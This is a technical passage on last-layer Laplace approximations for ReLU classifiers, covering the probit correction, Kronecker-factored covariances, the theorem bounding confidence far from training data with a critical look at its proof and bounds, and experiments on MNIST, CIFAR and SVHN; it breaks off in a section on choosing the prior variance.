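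The approximation does not move the two-class decision boundary, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. The denominator of z(x) is never less than 1, so z(x) is positive, negative or zero exactly where μᵀφ is. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the boundary is unchanged for any Gaussian over a two-class network's weights, as long as the prediction uses the linearised network and the probit formula. They contrast this with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over networks with randomly disabled units and can move the boundary.

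For the last layer, the exact integral also leaves the predicted class unchanged at a threshold of one half. The logit's distribution is symmetric about its mean, and σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), so the average probability is above one half exactly when the mean logit is above zero. This guarantee doesn't extend to other thresholds, so a system that acts when the probability exceeds 0.9 may act on fewer inputs after the correction.

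### More than two classes

With K classes, the last layer is a K × d matrix W with one row of weights per class, and the Gaussian covers all Kd entries. The curvature matrix has K² blocks, each d × d, one for each pair of classes. A training point with features φ and class probabilities p_1, …, p_K adds p_k(1 − p_k)φφᵀ to the block that pairs class k with itself, and −p_k p_l φφᵀ to the block that pairs class k with a different class l.

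The image classifier ResNet-152 has 2,048 features before its final layer, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the full matrix would have about 4.2 × 10^12 entries. A Kronecker-factored approximation replaces it with two smaller matrices, the K × K average of the class terms (A) and the d × d average of φφᵀ (B), which together have about 5.2 million entries. The approximation is exact if the class terms and the feature terms are uncorrelated across training points, but they rarely are, because the features determine the class probabilities.

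In the version that Kristiadi and colleagues use, the two factors of the covariance are

U = (√n A + I/σ0)⁻¹ and V = (√n B + I/σ0)⁻¹,

and the K logits for a new input are Gaussian with mean Wφ, evaluated at the MAP weights, and covariance (φᵀVφ)U. Splitting the prior between the factors is a shortcut. Multiplying them out produces two extra terms that are not in the true curvature, and these make the posterior somewhat too narrow.

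Softmax adds another set of flat directions, because adding the same vector to every row of W shifts the logits equally. The likelihood has no curvature in these d directions, so the posterior variance there is σ0². This variance does not affect an exact posterior average of the softmax outputs, because the shift cancels.

Gibbs's generalised probit formula divides each class's mean logit by √(1 + (π/8)v_k), where v_k is the variance of that logit, and applies the softmax to the results. It leaves out the correlations between logits.

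First, the formula includes the variance of the shift common to all logits, which should cancel. This shift adds σ0²‖φ‖²/K to the variance of every logit. With ten classes, σ0² = 1 and ‖φ‖² = 100, this added variance alone makes the formula divide every logit by at least 2.2, so the formula can understate confidence considerably.

The formula can also change the predicted class. Suppose two classes have independent logits with means of 3 and 2 and variances of 10 and 0. The formula turns the means into 1.35 and 2, which gives the first class a probability of 0.34. But the difference between the logits has a mean of 1, so the true average probability of the first class is about 0.61. Such a reversal requires very unequal variances. If all the classes have the same variance, the formula preserves their order.

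Sampling avoids both problems. It draws sets of K logits from their joint Gaussian, applies the softmax to each set and averages the results. Kristiadi and colleagues use 100 draws when no closed formula applies, which keeps the standard error of each probability below 0.05. The draws take little compute because they involve only the logits, and the network runs just once. Daxberger and colleagues compared many variants on image classification and found that the probit formula gave the best overall results for the last layer when they also considered compute, though sampling was sometimes better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

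### The algorithm and its cost

For two classes, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train the network as usual, or take a pretrained one. Keep its final-layer weights as μ and freeze the other layers.
2. Run the training set through the network once and compute φ_i and p_i for each point.
3. Add up p_i(1 − p_i)φ_iφ_iᵀ over all the points to obtain H.
4. Choose σ0², add 1/σ0² to each diagonal entry of H and invert the result to obtain Σ.
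5. For each new input, run the network once and compute μᵀφ and φᵀΣφ.
6. Divide μᵀφ by √(1 + (π/8)φᵀΣφ) and apply the sigmoid.

A constant feature equal to 1 accounts for the final layer's offset. With K classes, step 3 builds either the full curvature matrix or the factors A and B, and step 6 uses sampling or the generalised probit formula. Trying another value of σ0² requires repeating only steps 4 onwards. The table shows how the computational requirements grow with the number of training points n, the feature width d and the number of classes K, excluding the runs of the network itself.

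| | Two classes | K classes, full covariance | K classes, Kronecker factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the curvature | nd² | nK²d² | n(d² + K²) |
| Inverting it | d³ | K³d³ | d³ + K³ |
| Storing the result | d² | K²d² | d² + K² |
| Logit covariance for one input | d² | K²d² | d² + K² |

None of these computational requirements depends on the network's depth. For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues needed 23 seconds to fit the last-layer posterior. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for a Kronecker-factored posterior over all layers.

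Their published pseudocode follows these steps, except that it replaces the sum in step 3 with n times a running average over small batches, which gives more weight to later batches.

### From MacKay to variational last layers

Laplace published his approximation in 1774, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. MacKay's networks were small enough for him to treat all the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi and colleagues credit him with showing experimentally that the resulting uncertainty is naturally high in regions without training data.

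In 2015, Snoek and colleagues restricted the Bayesian treatment to the last layer for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's uncertainty to decide which experiment to run next. They replaced the standard model, a Gaussian process, with Bayesian linear regression on the features of a trained network. This reduced the growth in computation from cubic to linear in the number of observations.

The approach then spread, partly because it works with networks of any depth. Daxberger and colleagues released a software library for Laplace approximations that by default fits a Kronecker-factored posterior over the last layer of a pretrained network. This default works with any architecture that has a fully connected final layer, and they also applied it to transformers that classify online comments and product reviews.

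Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, fit the Gaussian during training instead of afterwards. They treat its mean and covariance as trainable parameters and adjust them together with the features. The objective is a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels after averaging over the last layer's weights. For a training point with features φ and correct class c, the bound contains the term

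m_c − ln Σ_k exp(m_k + ½v_k),

where the sum runs over the classes, and m_k and v_k are the mean and variance of the logit for class k. (The term also allows for extra noise in the logits, omitted here.) A large variance at a training point lowers this term, while a separate penalty keeps the Gaussian from moving too far from the prior.

The bound requires no sampling, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the feature width. However, it is not tight, and the version that Harrison and colleagues present drops the correlations between the weights of different classes. They warn that maximising the exact marginal likelihood over flexible features can make the posterior far too narrow, though the randomness of small training batches prevented this in their experiments. The method also works with frozen features, where it replaces only the Laplace step.

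*CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same covariance to regression, where it sets the width of prediction intervals. The method weights each training point by 1/h², where h² is the estimated noise variance, so noisy observations count for less. On real datasets, its intervals were modestly more efficient than those based on estimated noise alone. In classification the weighting appears to go the other way, because a point with p = 0.5 has the noisiest label and the largest weight. It gets the largest weight because the probability also responds most strongly to changes in the logit at that point.

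In *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026) instead make the weights of a hidden ReLU layer uncertain and keep the linear layer after it fixed. They compute the exact distribution of each output from its characteristic function, the Fourier transform of its density. This distribution can be skewed, whereas a linear layer with Gaussian weights always produces Gaussian logits.

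### Features learned from the same data

Because the features are frozen, Σ describes uncertainty about w for only one particular φ, even though training also fitted φ to the same labels. Suppose the example network has a third hidden unit that outputs ReLU(x − 2). This unit outputs zero at both training locations, so the data do not constrain its final-layer weight, whose posterior variance is σ0². At x = 5 the unit outputs 3, which adds 9σ0² to the variance of the logit. A network without this unit would fit the data equally well, without the extra variance.

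## The proof that last-layer uncertainty keeps confidence below one

An ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches one far from the data because its logit grows in proportion to distance. When the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to distance. The prediction far away depends on the ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation, which approaches a finite limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove this for two classes.

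### The theorem and its proof

Let φ be a fixed ReLU network that maps an input to d features, and let the logit be wᵀφ(x), where w is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Write z(x) for the logit after the probit correction, so that the confidence is σ(|z(x)|). Theorem 2.4 states that for every input x,

lim σ(|z(δx)|) ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λmin(Σ)) ) as δ → ∞.

Here λmin(Σ), the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, is the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine best. If this variance is positive, the right-hand side is below one. The second part of the theorem is that if φ has no offsets, the confidence far out along a ray never exceeds its limit.

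The proof of the first part has five steps.

1. Every ray ends in a single region, on which φ is affine. For all large enough δ, therefore, φ(δx) = δUx + c, with a fixed matrix U and a fixed vector c.
2. Substituting this into the probit formula gives |z(δx)| = |μᵀ(δUx + c)| / √(1 + (π/8)(δUx + c)ᵀΣ(δUx + c)).
3. Dividing the top and bottom by δ gives |μᵀ(Ux + c/δ)| / √(1/δ² + (π/8)(Ux + c/δ)ᵀΣ(Ux + c/δ)).
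4. As δ grows, 1/δ² and c/δ vanish, which leaves |μᵀUx| / √((π/8)(Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux)).
5. The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖Ux‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The quadratic form in the denominator is at least λmin(Σ)‖Ux‖². The length ‖Ux‖ cancels, and because the sigmoid is an increasing function, the bound follows.

With a single setting of the weights, Σ is zero and the denominator in step 2 is 1, so nothing offsets the factor δ in the numerator.

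Step 4 fails if Ux is zero, because it then divides zero by zero. A shorter argument covers that case too. For any feature vector φ other than zero,

|μᵀφ| / √(1 + (π/8)φᵀΣφ) < ‖μ‖‖φ‖ / √((π/8) λmin(Σ)‖φ‖²) = ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λmin(Σ)).

This inequality involves no limit and no property of ReLU, so the bound holds at every input and for any feature map. The ReLU structure matters instead because it makes the confidence along each ray converge to a limit.

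### More data brings the certainty back

In the two-unit example network, each final-layer weight has a mean of 2.20 in absolute value and, under a nearly flat prior, a variance of 1/(0.09n), where n is the number of training points at each location. For positive x, the mean logit is 2.20x and its variance is x²/(0.09n). The limit of z is therefore

2.20 × √(0.09n × 8/π) ≈ 1.05√n.

For n = 10 the limit is 3.33, which gives a confidence of 0.965. The theorem's bound is higher, at 0.991, because it allows for a feature vector pointing along μ = (2.20, −2.20). No input produces such a vector, since ReLU features are never negative.

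| Input x | Single weight setting | Gaussian, n = 10 | Gaussian, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.934 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.960 | 0.99997 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.965 | 1 − 3.6 × 10^−15 |

With a thousand points at each location, the limiting confidence is still below one, but the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use would round it to 1. The correction also takes effect too far from the data to matter, reducing the logit by a factor of √2 only at x = 15.1, where the uncorrected logit is already 33. Ten is the smallest n for which exactly 90% of the labels can agree, so under a flat prior the limiting confidence is at least 0.965 in every version of this example.

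The same growth with sample size appears in other networks. A sharper use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |z| ≤ √((8/π) μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) at every input. Inserting the Laplace covariance turns the quadratic form into

μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = ‖μ‖²/σ0² + p_1(1 − p_1)m_1² + … + p_n(1 − p_n)m_n²,

where the sum runs over all training points, and p_i and m_i are the predicted probability and the logit at point i. A single point can contribute at most 0.44, which happens at a logit of about 2.4. The ceiling on z can therefore rise in proportion to the square root of the number of training points, but no faster once the first term is negligible.

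Points that the network classifies with near certainty contribute much less. At a probability of 0.999 the contribution is 0.048, about a ninth of the contribution at 0.9. A network that fits its labels almost perfectly therefore has more posterior variance than one would expect from the size of its training set. Even so, 50,000 such points allow z to reach about 78, so the ceiling is useless as a practical guarantee. If confidence does stay low far from the training data, it must be because the features there point in directions that the data determine poorly.

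In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that their earlier bound "can be loose". They also point out that the limit is only a constant below one and need not be near one half.

### The limit without the probit approximation

The theorem concerns the probit formula, which only approximates the average of the sigmoid over the Gaussian. The exact limit has a simpler form. Far out along the ray, the logit is δs + t, where s = wᵀUx is its slope and t = wᵀc is its intercept. Both vary with w. As δ grows, σ(δs + t) tends to 1 for every w with a positive slope and to 0 for every w with a negative slope. A slope of exactly zero has probability zero, provided that the slope has some variance. The sigmoid never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so the limit of the average equals the average of the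 limits:

p(y = 1 | δx, D) → P(s > 0) = Φ( μᵀUx / √((Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux)) )

The confidence far from the training data is therefore Φ(r), where r is the absolute mean slope divided by the slope's standard deviation. The probit approximation replaces Φ(r) with σ(1.60r), which is slightly lower.

| r | Probit limit | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.690 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.977 |
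| 3 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

In the example network, r is 0.66√n. For n = 10, the exact limit is 0.981, compared with 0.965 from the probit formula. For n = 1,000, the exact limit differs from 1 by about 10^−96, because a Gaussian's tail shrinks much faster than a sigmoid's.

The exact average can therefore exceed the theorem's bound. If the example network had only its first hidden unit, the bound would be 0.965 and the exact limit would be 0.981. Replacing the bound with Φ(‖μ‖/√λmin(Σ)) fixes this, and the new bound is still below one whenever every direction has positive variance. It holds at every input because averaging the sigmoid over a Gaussian logit never gives more confidence than the probability that the logit has the same sign as its mean.

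The Gaussian only approximates the posterior. Under a flat prior and with n = 10, the exact posterior of p = σ(w), the probability of class 1 at x = 1, is a Beta(9, 1) distribution. The weight w is positive when p exceeds one half, which happens with probability 1 − 2^−9, or about 0.998. So exact Bayesian inference gives higher confidence than the Laplace approximation far from the data, as it does at x = 1.

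### Whether this confidence is a mistake

The exact limit is the posterior probability that the logit favors one class rather than the other along the ray. If 900 of a thousand points at x = 1 belong to class 1, the weight is almost certainly positive. Class 1 must then be nearly certain at x = 1,000, if the logit really is a straight line through the origin. The freezing-point classifier, trained on mild temperatures, is correctly confident at 2,000 °C for the same reason.

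Every setting of w makes the logit continue in a straight line, so averaging over w does not account for the possibility that the pattern breaks down far from the data. If someone gave that possibility a 2% chance, with both classes then equally likely, their confidence there could never exceed 0.99, however many points they had at x = 1. They would leave at least 1% for the other class, whereas the Gaussian leaves 10^−96.

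In their paper on infinite features, Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to uncertainty that is missing because the network has finitely many ReLU features. That is a reasonable diagnosis for images, where nobody expects a logit to stay linear a thousand times farther from the data. But it rejects the model's assumption about unseen regions, since the posterior is what Bayes' rule requires under that model. The theorem accounts for uncertain weights but still assumes linearity.

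The proof doesn't use Bayes' rule, and Kristiadi and colleagues state that the Gaussian need not be a posterior. They tested this on small artificial datasets with an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction and ignores the curvature of the loss. Confidence far from the training data was again a constant below one, but predictions near the data lacked structure. The guarantee alone is therefore not evidence that a particular distribution over the weights is good.

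### Confidence rises along the ray

The second part of the theorem sounds reassuring, since it says that confidence stays at or below its limit. It does so by rising towards the limit from below. Without offsets, φ(δx) = δφ(x) for every positive δ. Writing a for μᵀφ(x) and b for φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x),

|z(δx)| = δ|a| / √(1 + (π/8)δ²b),

and the derivative with respect to δ is |a| / (1 + (π/8)δ²b)^(3/2). This is positive at every distance unless a is zero. Confidence therefore starts at one half at the origin and increases all the way out. The exact average behaves in the same way.

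In a bias-free network with a Gaussian over the last layer, confidence on a scaled-up copy of a training input is therefore never lower than on the original. In the example network with n = 10, confidence stays below one but rises from 0.862 at the training points to 0.965 far away from them.

Offsets in the hidden units allow confidence to decline. Suppose the example network with n = 1,000 also has the hidden unit ReLU(x − 2), whose final-layer weight the data do not constrain. Weight decay leaves this weight at zero, so beyond x = 2 the unit adds nothing to the mean logit but adds σ0²(x − 2)² to the logit's variance. With σ0² = 10, confidence changes as follows.

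| Input x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.900 | 0.987 | 0.951 | 0.861 | 0.799 | 0.752 |

Confidence rises until the new unit activates, then falls. The two original features alone would have produced near certainty, and the limit is lower entirely because of the new unit, which the training data never activated.

### The effect of the prior variance

For each eigenvalue λ of the curvature matrix H, the covariance has an eigenvalue σ0² / (1 + σ0²λ), which increases with σ0² and approaches 1/λ. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that raising the prior variance σ0² never raises the confidence at a given input (Proposition 2.5 for all layers, Proposition A.4 for the last layer). As σ0² tends to zero, the confidence approaches that of the ordinary network.

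The levelling off limits how far a larger prior variance can lower the confidence. In the original example network with n = 10, the data constrain the weights on both features, so no prior variance can bring the confidence far from the data below 0.965. With the extra unit, the loss has no curvature in one weight direction, and the confidence for large positive x tends to one half as σ0² grows.

Both propositions also include a bound for an infinitely wide prior, and the bound as printed cannot be right. For the last layer it is

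σ( |μᵀφ| / (1 + √((π/8) λmax(H)‖φ‖²)) ).

At x = 1 with n = 10, λmax(H) is 0.9 and the formula gives 0.799, yet the actual confidence under a flat prior is 0.862. The printed bound also falls as the curvature grows, so it would imply less confidence with more data. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance tends to 1/λmax(H), and the inequality used in the main proof then gives

σ( |μᵀφ| / √(1 + (π/8)‖φ‖² / λmax(H)) ),

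which equals 0.862 here. The mistake does not affect the claim that confidence never increases with the prior variance.

That claim depends on holding the mean μ fixed, as people do when they tune σ0² after training. Retraining the last layer under the new prior can make the opposite true, because a tight prior also shrinks the weights. The table shows the far-away confidence of the example network with n = 10.

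| Prior variance σ0² | Mean held fixed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.859 |

If the mean is held fixed, a small prior variance leaves large weights with hardly any uncertainty. Retraining removes this mismatch, but at σ0² = 0.1 it also shrinks the weight from 2.20 to 0.32, and the network becomes badly underconfident at its training points.

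Kristiadi and colleagues advise against simply making the prior variance σ0² as large as possible, since this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Choosing σ0² to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels does not solve the problem either, because the held-out points lie close to the training data and provide no information about the limit of confidence far from it.

### When all the weights are uncertain

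Theorem 2.3 gives a similar guarantee for a Gaussian over all p weights of the network. It uses the linearised network, whose logit at x is Gaussian. The mean is the ordinary logit, and the variance is dᵀΣd, where d contains the derivative of the logit with respect to each weight. On the region where the ray ends, the ordinary logit is uᵀx + c. The vector u holds the slopes with respect to the n inputs, and it depends on the weights of every layer. The theorem states that

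lim σ(|z(δx)|) ≤ σ( ‖u‖ / (s_min(J) √((π/8) λmin(Σ))) ) as δ → ∞.

The matrix J contains the derivatives of the slopes u with respect to the weights. Far from the data, d grows like δJᵀx, so the numerator and denominator are again proportional to δ, and the rest of the proof follows the same steps. The smallest singular value of J, s_min(J), is the least amount by which Jᵀ stretches any input of length one. It measures how strongly the weights affect the slope in the least sensitive input direction. If it is zero, small changes to the weights don't alter the slope in that direction, and the bound becomes infinite.

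In a network with one hidden layer, s_min(J) is at least the norm of the final-layer weights on the active units, so it is positive unless all those weights are zero. Both u and J differ between regions, so a single bound for all rays must be the largest of the bounds for the regions that extend to infinity. The last-layer bound already applies to all rays because μ and Σ are the same everywhere.

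Making every weight uncertain does not necessarily lower confidence far from the training data. For positive x, the example network's logit is the product of an input weight of 1, a final-layer weight of 2.20 and x, so its slope is the product of the two weights. The slope's derivatives with respect to the input and final-layer weights are 2.20 and 1, so s_min(J) is 2.41. But the slope is also the logit at x = 1, which the training data determine directly. Under a nearly flat prior, the slope's variance is 1/(0.09n) whichever weights are free to vary, and the confidence limit for n = 10 is again 0.965.

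### More than two classes

Kristiadi and colleagues proved their theorems only for two classes and thought an extension to more was not straightforward, even with closed formulas such as Gibbs's. Eschenhagen and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, supplied one based on the generalised probit formula. Let the final-layer weights for class k have mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, and define

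b_k = ‖μ_k‖ / √((π/8) λmin(Σ_k)).

For a ReLU network without offsets, the probability of the predicted class c far out along any ray then satisfies

p_c ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(b_k + b_c))), summed over all classes k other than c.

The bound holds because each corrected logit lies between −b_k and b_k, so the logit for class c can exceed that for class k by at most b_k + b_c. With ten classes and every b_k equal to 1, the bound on confidence is 0.45. It rises to 0.978 when every b_k is 3 and 0.9996 when every b_k is 5. The bound tends to one as the variances shrink to zero, and to 1/K for K classes as they grow without limit. The restriction to networks without offsets is unnecessary. The two-class inequality for a single feature vector applies to each corrected logit separately, so the bound holds at every input, and a constant feature can account for the final layer's offsets.

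The exact limit doesn't depend on the generalised probit formula, which ignores correlations between logits and can misjudge the average considerably. As δ grows, the softmax for each setting of the weights puts all the probability on the class with the steepest slope. Averaged over the weights, the probability of a class therefore tends to the probability that its slope is the steepest. If the covariance of the weights is positive in every direction and Ux is not zero, every class has some chance of having the steepest slope, so no class reaches a probability of one even in the limit.

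Eschenhagen and colleagues also proved a bound for mixtures. They train several networks from different random starting points, fit a last-layer Gaussian to each and average the predictions. The mixture's bound is the weighted average of its components' bounds. They suggest that it can be tighter than the bound for a single network, but with equal weights it is no tighter than the components' bounds are on average. Mixing can still lower the actual confidence because the components may favour different classes along the same ray, which the bound does not account for.

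### Fixed features, positive variances and rays

The theorem treats the features φ as known, although training fitted them to the same labels. The bound requires only that φ be fixed, so it still holds for whatever features training finds, including those of a network with smooth activation functions. The mixture theorem extends it to several sets of features at once. The last-layer version cannot show how much lower the confidence would be if uncertainty about φ were included.

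The covariance must be positive in every direction. For a Laplace approximation with a finite training set and a positive prior variance this is automatic, since

λmin(Σ) = 1 / (1/σ0² + λmax(H)).

The condition matters for schemes that reduce computation by keeping some final-layer weights fixed. If the weight on the first unit of the example network stays at 2.20 and only the weight on the second unit is uncertain, the logit has no variance for positive x. Confidence therefore tends to one as x grows, just as it does without a Gaussian over the weights.

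The theorem covers inputs that move away from the origin along a ray, but an input can differ from the training data in other ways. A ray that starts at another point also eventually stays in one linear region, so the same calculation gives the limit of the confidence along it. The upper bound on confidence holds for every feature vector, so it also applies to inputs that follow no particular path. But the bound is the same for training inputs, so it gives no reason to expect lower confidence on unfamiliar ones.

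## What the experiments show about confidence near and far from the data

Under the theorem, confidence far from the training data stays below one, but the level it approaches depends on the trained network and the prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues measured it in 2020 on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using LeNet for MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet for the other three, and averaged the results over ten trials. To create such distant inputs, they scaled 2,000 images of uniform noise by 100 in the two-class experiments and by 2,000 in the others.

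### Two classes

For each collection, Kristiadi and colleagues picked the two classes hardest to tell apart and trained a network to separate them. The table gives mean maximum confidence (MMC) and, in the last two columns, the AUROC for separating test images from noise. All values are percentages.

| Two-class data | Test images, MAP | Test images, temperature scaling | Test images, last-layer Laplace | Noise, MAP | Noise, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, MAP | AUROC, last-layer Laplace |
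|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 90.5 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 50.6 | 11.3 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 98.2 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 93.6 |

On three of the four datasets, confidence on the noise fell to within four points of one half. The ordinary SVHN network's AUROC averaged 50.5% but varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Temperature scaling left confidence on the noise at 95.9% or higher. Kristiadi and colleagues also scaled up the test images, and with the last-layer Gaussian the network's confidence on these images levelled off near one half.

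Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, by 19 to 28 points. The predicted classes, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same. Whether the new confidence is too low depends on that accuracy, which Kristiadi and colleagues do not report for these networks. They do not report two-class calibration errors either.

The temperature-scaled confidence is a rough estimate of accuracy, because the fitted temperature makes average confidence match average accuracy on the validation images when each image is weighted by the size of its logit. If the temperature-scaled values in the table are close to the true accuracies, the last-layer method was underconfident by about 21 points on MNIST, 14 on CIFAR-10, 18 on SVHN and 8 on CIFAR-100. The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. By this estimate, the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks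 were about as badly calibrated as the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, which had an ECE of 16.5% but was overconfident.

### Noise with ten or a hundred classes

With more classes, Kristiadi and colleagues used Kronecker factors for the last layer and averaged over 100 draws of the logits. They also tested two Laplace approximations over all layers, one with a diagonal covariance and one with Kronecker factors, and averaged over 20 sampled networks for each. Each cell gives the confidence on noise, followed by the AUROC.

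| Training data | MAP | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 9.6 | 84.9 / 53.7 | 55.6 / 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 / 10.9 | 17.4 / 100.0 | 60.7 / 89.6 | 61.8 / 87.6 |
| SVHN | 98.7 / 11.9 | 27.5 / 99.6 | 60.8 / 92.8 | 62.4 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 99.9 | 41.5 / 84.2 | 37.1 / 84.2 |

In the MNIST row, the last-layer method remained almost certain about the noise and was usually more confident about it than about real digits, while the Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers separated the two well. The last-layer result contradicts the paper's summary that "all the Bayesian methods perform well" far from the data.

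On the other three datasets the last-layer method did best, and on two of them its confidence was close to the lowest value that 100 draws normally produce. Far from the data, nearly every draw puts almost all the probability on one class, so the averaged confidence is the share of draws that favor the most common class. If every class were equally likely to be favored, chance alone would make that share average about 15% with ten classes and about 4% with a hundred. The observed values were 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.9% on CIFAR-100.

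Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the method was less effective on MNIST. They suggest that the architecture and training procedure may have left the eigenvalues of the covariance too small, but they report no eigenvalues. Their other experiments suggest that training matters. On MNIST networks trained with Outlier Exposure, the last-layer method lowered confidence on the scaled noise to 66.0%, with an AUROC of 95.9%. On networks trained with ACET, confidence stayed at 100.0%, and the Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers also failed.

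A second possible explanation is that noise images mainly activate features whose last-layer weights the training digits determine well, so the last layer adds little uncertainty. An approximation over all layers can still add variance through the earlier weights.

That does not explain why the approximations over all layers did worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The number of draws has some effect, since even with ten equally likely classes the largest share of 20 draws would average about 22%, but that is far below the observed 61%. Tuning may account for more of the difference. Random changes in every layer disturb predictions on familiar images, which limits how large a prior variance the tuning can choose. The CIFAR-10 test results fit this explanation, because the approximations over all layers reduced confidence on test images more than the last-layer method did.

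Kristiadi and colleagues also replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process and trained it together with the features, a method called deep kernel learning. Its confidence on the noise was between 43.1% and 58.6% on all four datasets, including MNIST, where its AUROC was 99.7%. They judge last-layer Laplace to be generally better. Last-layer Laplace did have lower mean confidence on unfamiliar images, but the two methods were closer by AUROC, which was higher for deep kernel learning on five of the twelve pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. Deep kernel learning also requires retraining the network.

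### Calibration on the test images

Confidence on familiar images fell much less with ten or a hundred classes than with two. The table gives the mean confidence on test images, followed by the ECE that Kristiadi and colleagues published.

| Training data | MAP | Temperature scaling | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 6.7 | 99.5 / 11.4 | 98.4 / 6.9 | 84.5 / 15.5 | 92.9 / 9.7 |
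| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 / 13.1 | 95.4 / 3.6 | 92.8 / 3.6 | 88.4 / 6.9 | 86.5 / 7.9 |
| SVHN | 98.5 / 10.1 | 97.4 / 2.1 | 93.2 / 5.2 | 88.8 / 8.3 | 90.8 / 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 / 8.1 | 78.9 / 6.4 | 74.6 / 4.8 | 76.4 / 4.7 | 73.4 / 5.6 |

These calibration errors were lower for the last-layer method than for the ordinary network everywhere except MNIST, and were roughly the same as for temperature scaling. However, some of them cannot be ordinary ECEs, because an ECE is at most the error rate plus the amount by which mean confidence falls short of 100%. The ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 99.2%, so an ECE of 6.7% would require it to misclassify at least 5.9% of the digits, whereas a LeNet normally misclassifies about 1%.

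The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives an error rate of at least 10.2%, which is also high for this kind of network. Averaging the gaps over bins without weighting by bin size could produce such figures, because the few predictions with middling confidence would then count as much as the many confident ones. If so, the published calibration errors are a poor guide to a typical prediction.

The mean confidences are easier to interpret. If we again take the temperature-scaled confidence as an estimate of accuracy, the last-layer method was underconfident by 1 to 4 points and the Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers by 6 to 9 points.

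### Unfamiliar images within the normal pixel range

The benefits were smaller nearer the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues tested each network on two other image collections. For example, they tested the MNIST network on handwritten letters and photographs of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers and rooms. The last-layer Gaussian lowered mean confidence on these images by 10 to 27 points. It raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Confidence on familiar images also fell, so the ranking of inputs by confidence changed much less than the confidence values did.

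Approximations over all layers did not always improve how well confidence ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 95.8% for the ordinary network, 96.4% with the last-layer Gaussian approximation and 94.8% with the Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers.

On MNIST digits rotated by increasing angles, all three Laplace methods had a lower Brier score than the ordinary and temperature-scaled networks. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so lower is better. It measures accuracy as well as calibration.

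The last-layer method failed on noise images found by searching for high confidence within the normal pixel range. As in ACET, the search changed each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3 to maximise the ordinary network's confidence. On the resulting images, the last-layer method's confidence was between 97.6% and 100.0%, and its AUROC was never above 32.5%. A Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors over all layers did better only on MNIST, where its AUROC was 69.2%.

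The same search had almost no effect on the scaled noise, because a change of 0.3 is tiny compared with its pixel values. On CIFAR-10, last-layer confidence was therefore 17.4% on altered noise far from the data and 99.7% on altered noise inside the pixel range, which is the only one of the two that a classifier of ordinary images will receive.

Kristiadi and colleagues also combined the last-layer Gaussian with training on unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, confidence on altered noise was 78.1% without the Gaussian and 76.8% with it, so training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in confidence there. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Gaussian lowered confidence from 100.0% to 16.0%. The two methods do not always combine well. On a CIFAR-100 network trained with Outlier Exposure, the Gaussian lowered confidence on the scaled noise from 100.0% to 25.3%, but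 the AUROC was only 64.5%, compared with 99.9% after standard training.

### Choosing the prior variance

Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance σ0² after training by minimising

(average cross-entropy on validation images) − 0.25 × (average entropy of the predictions on noise).

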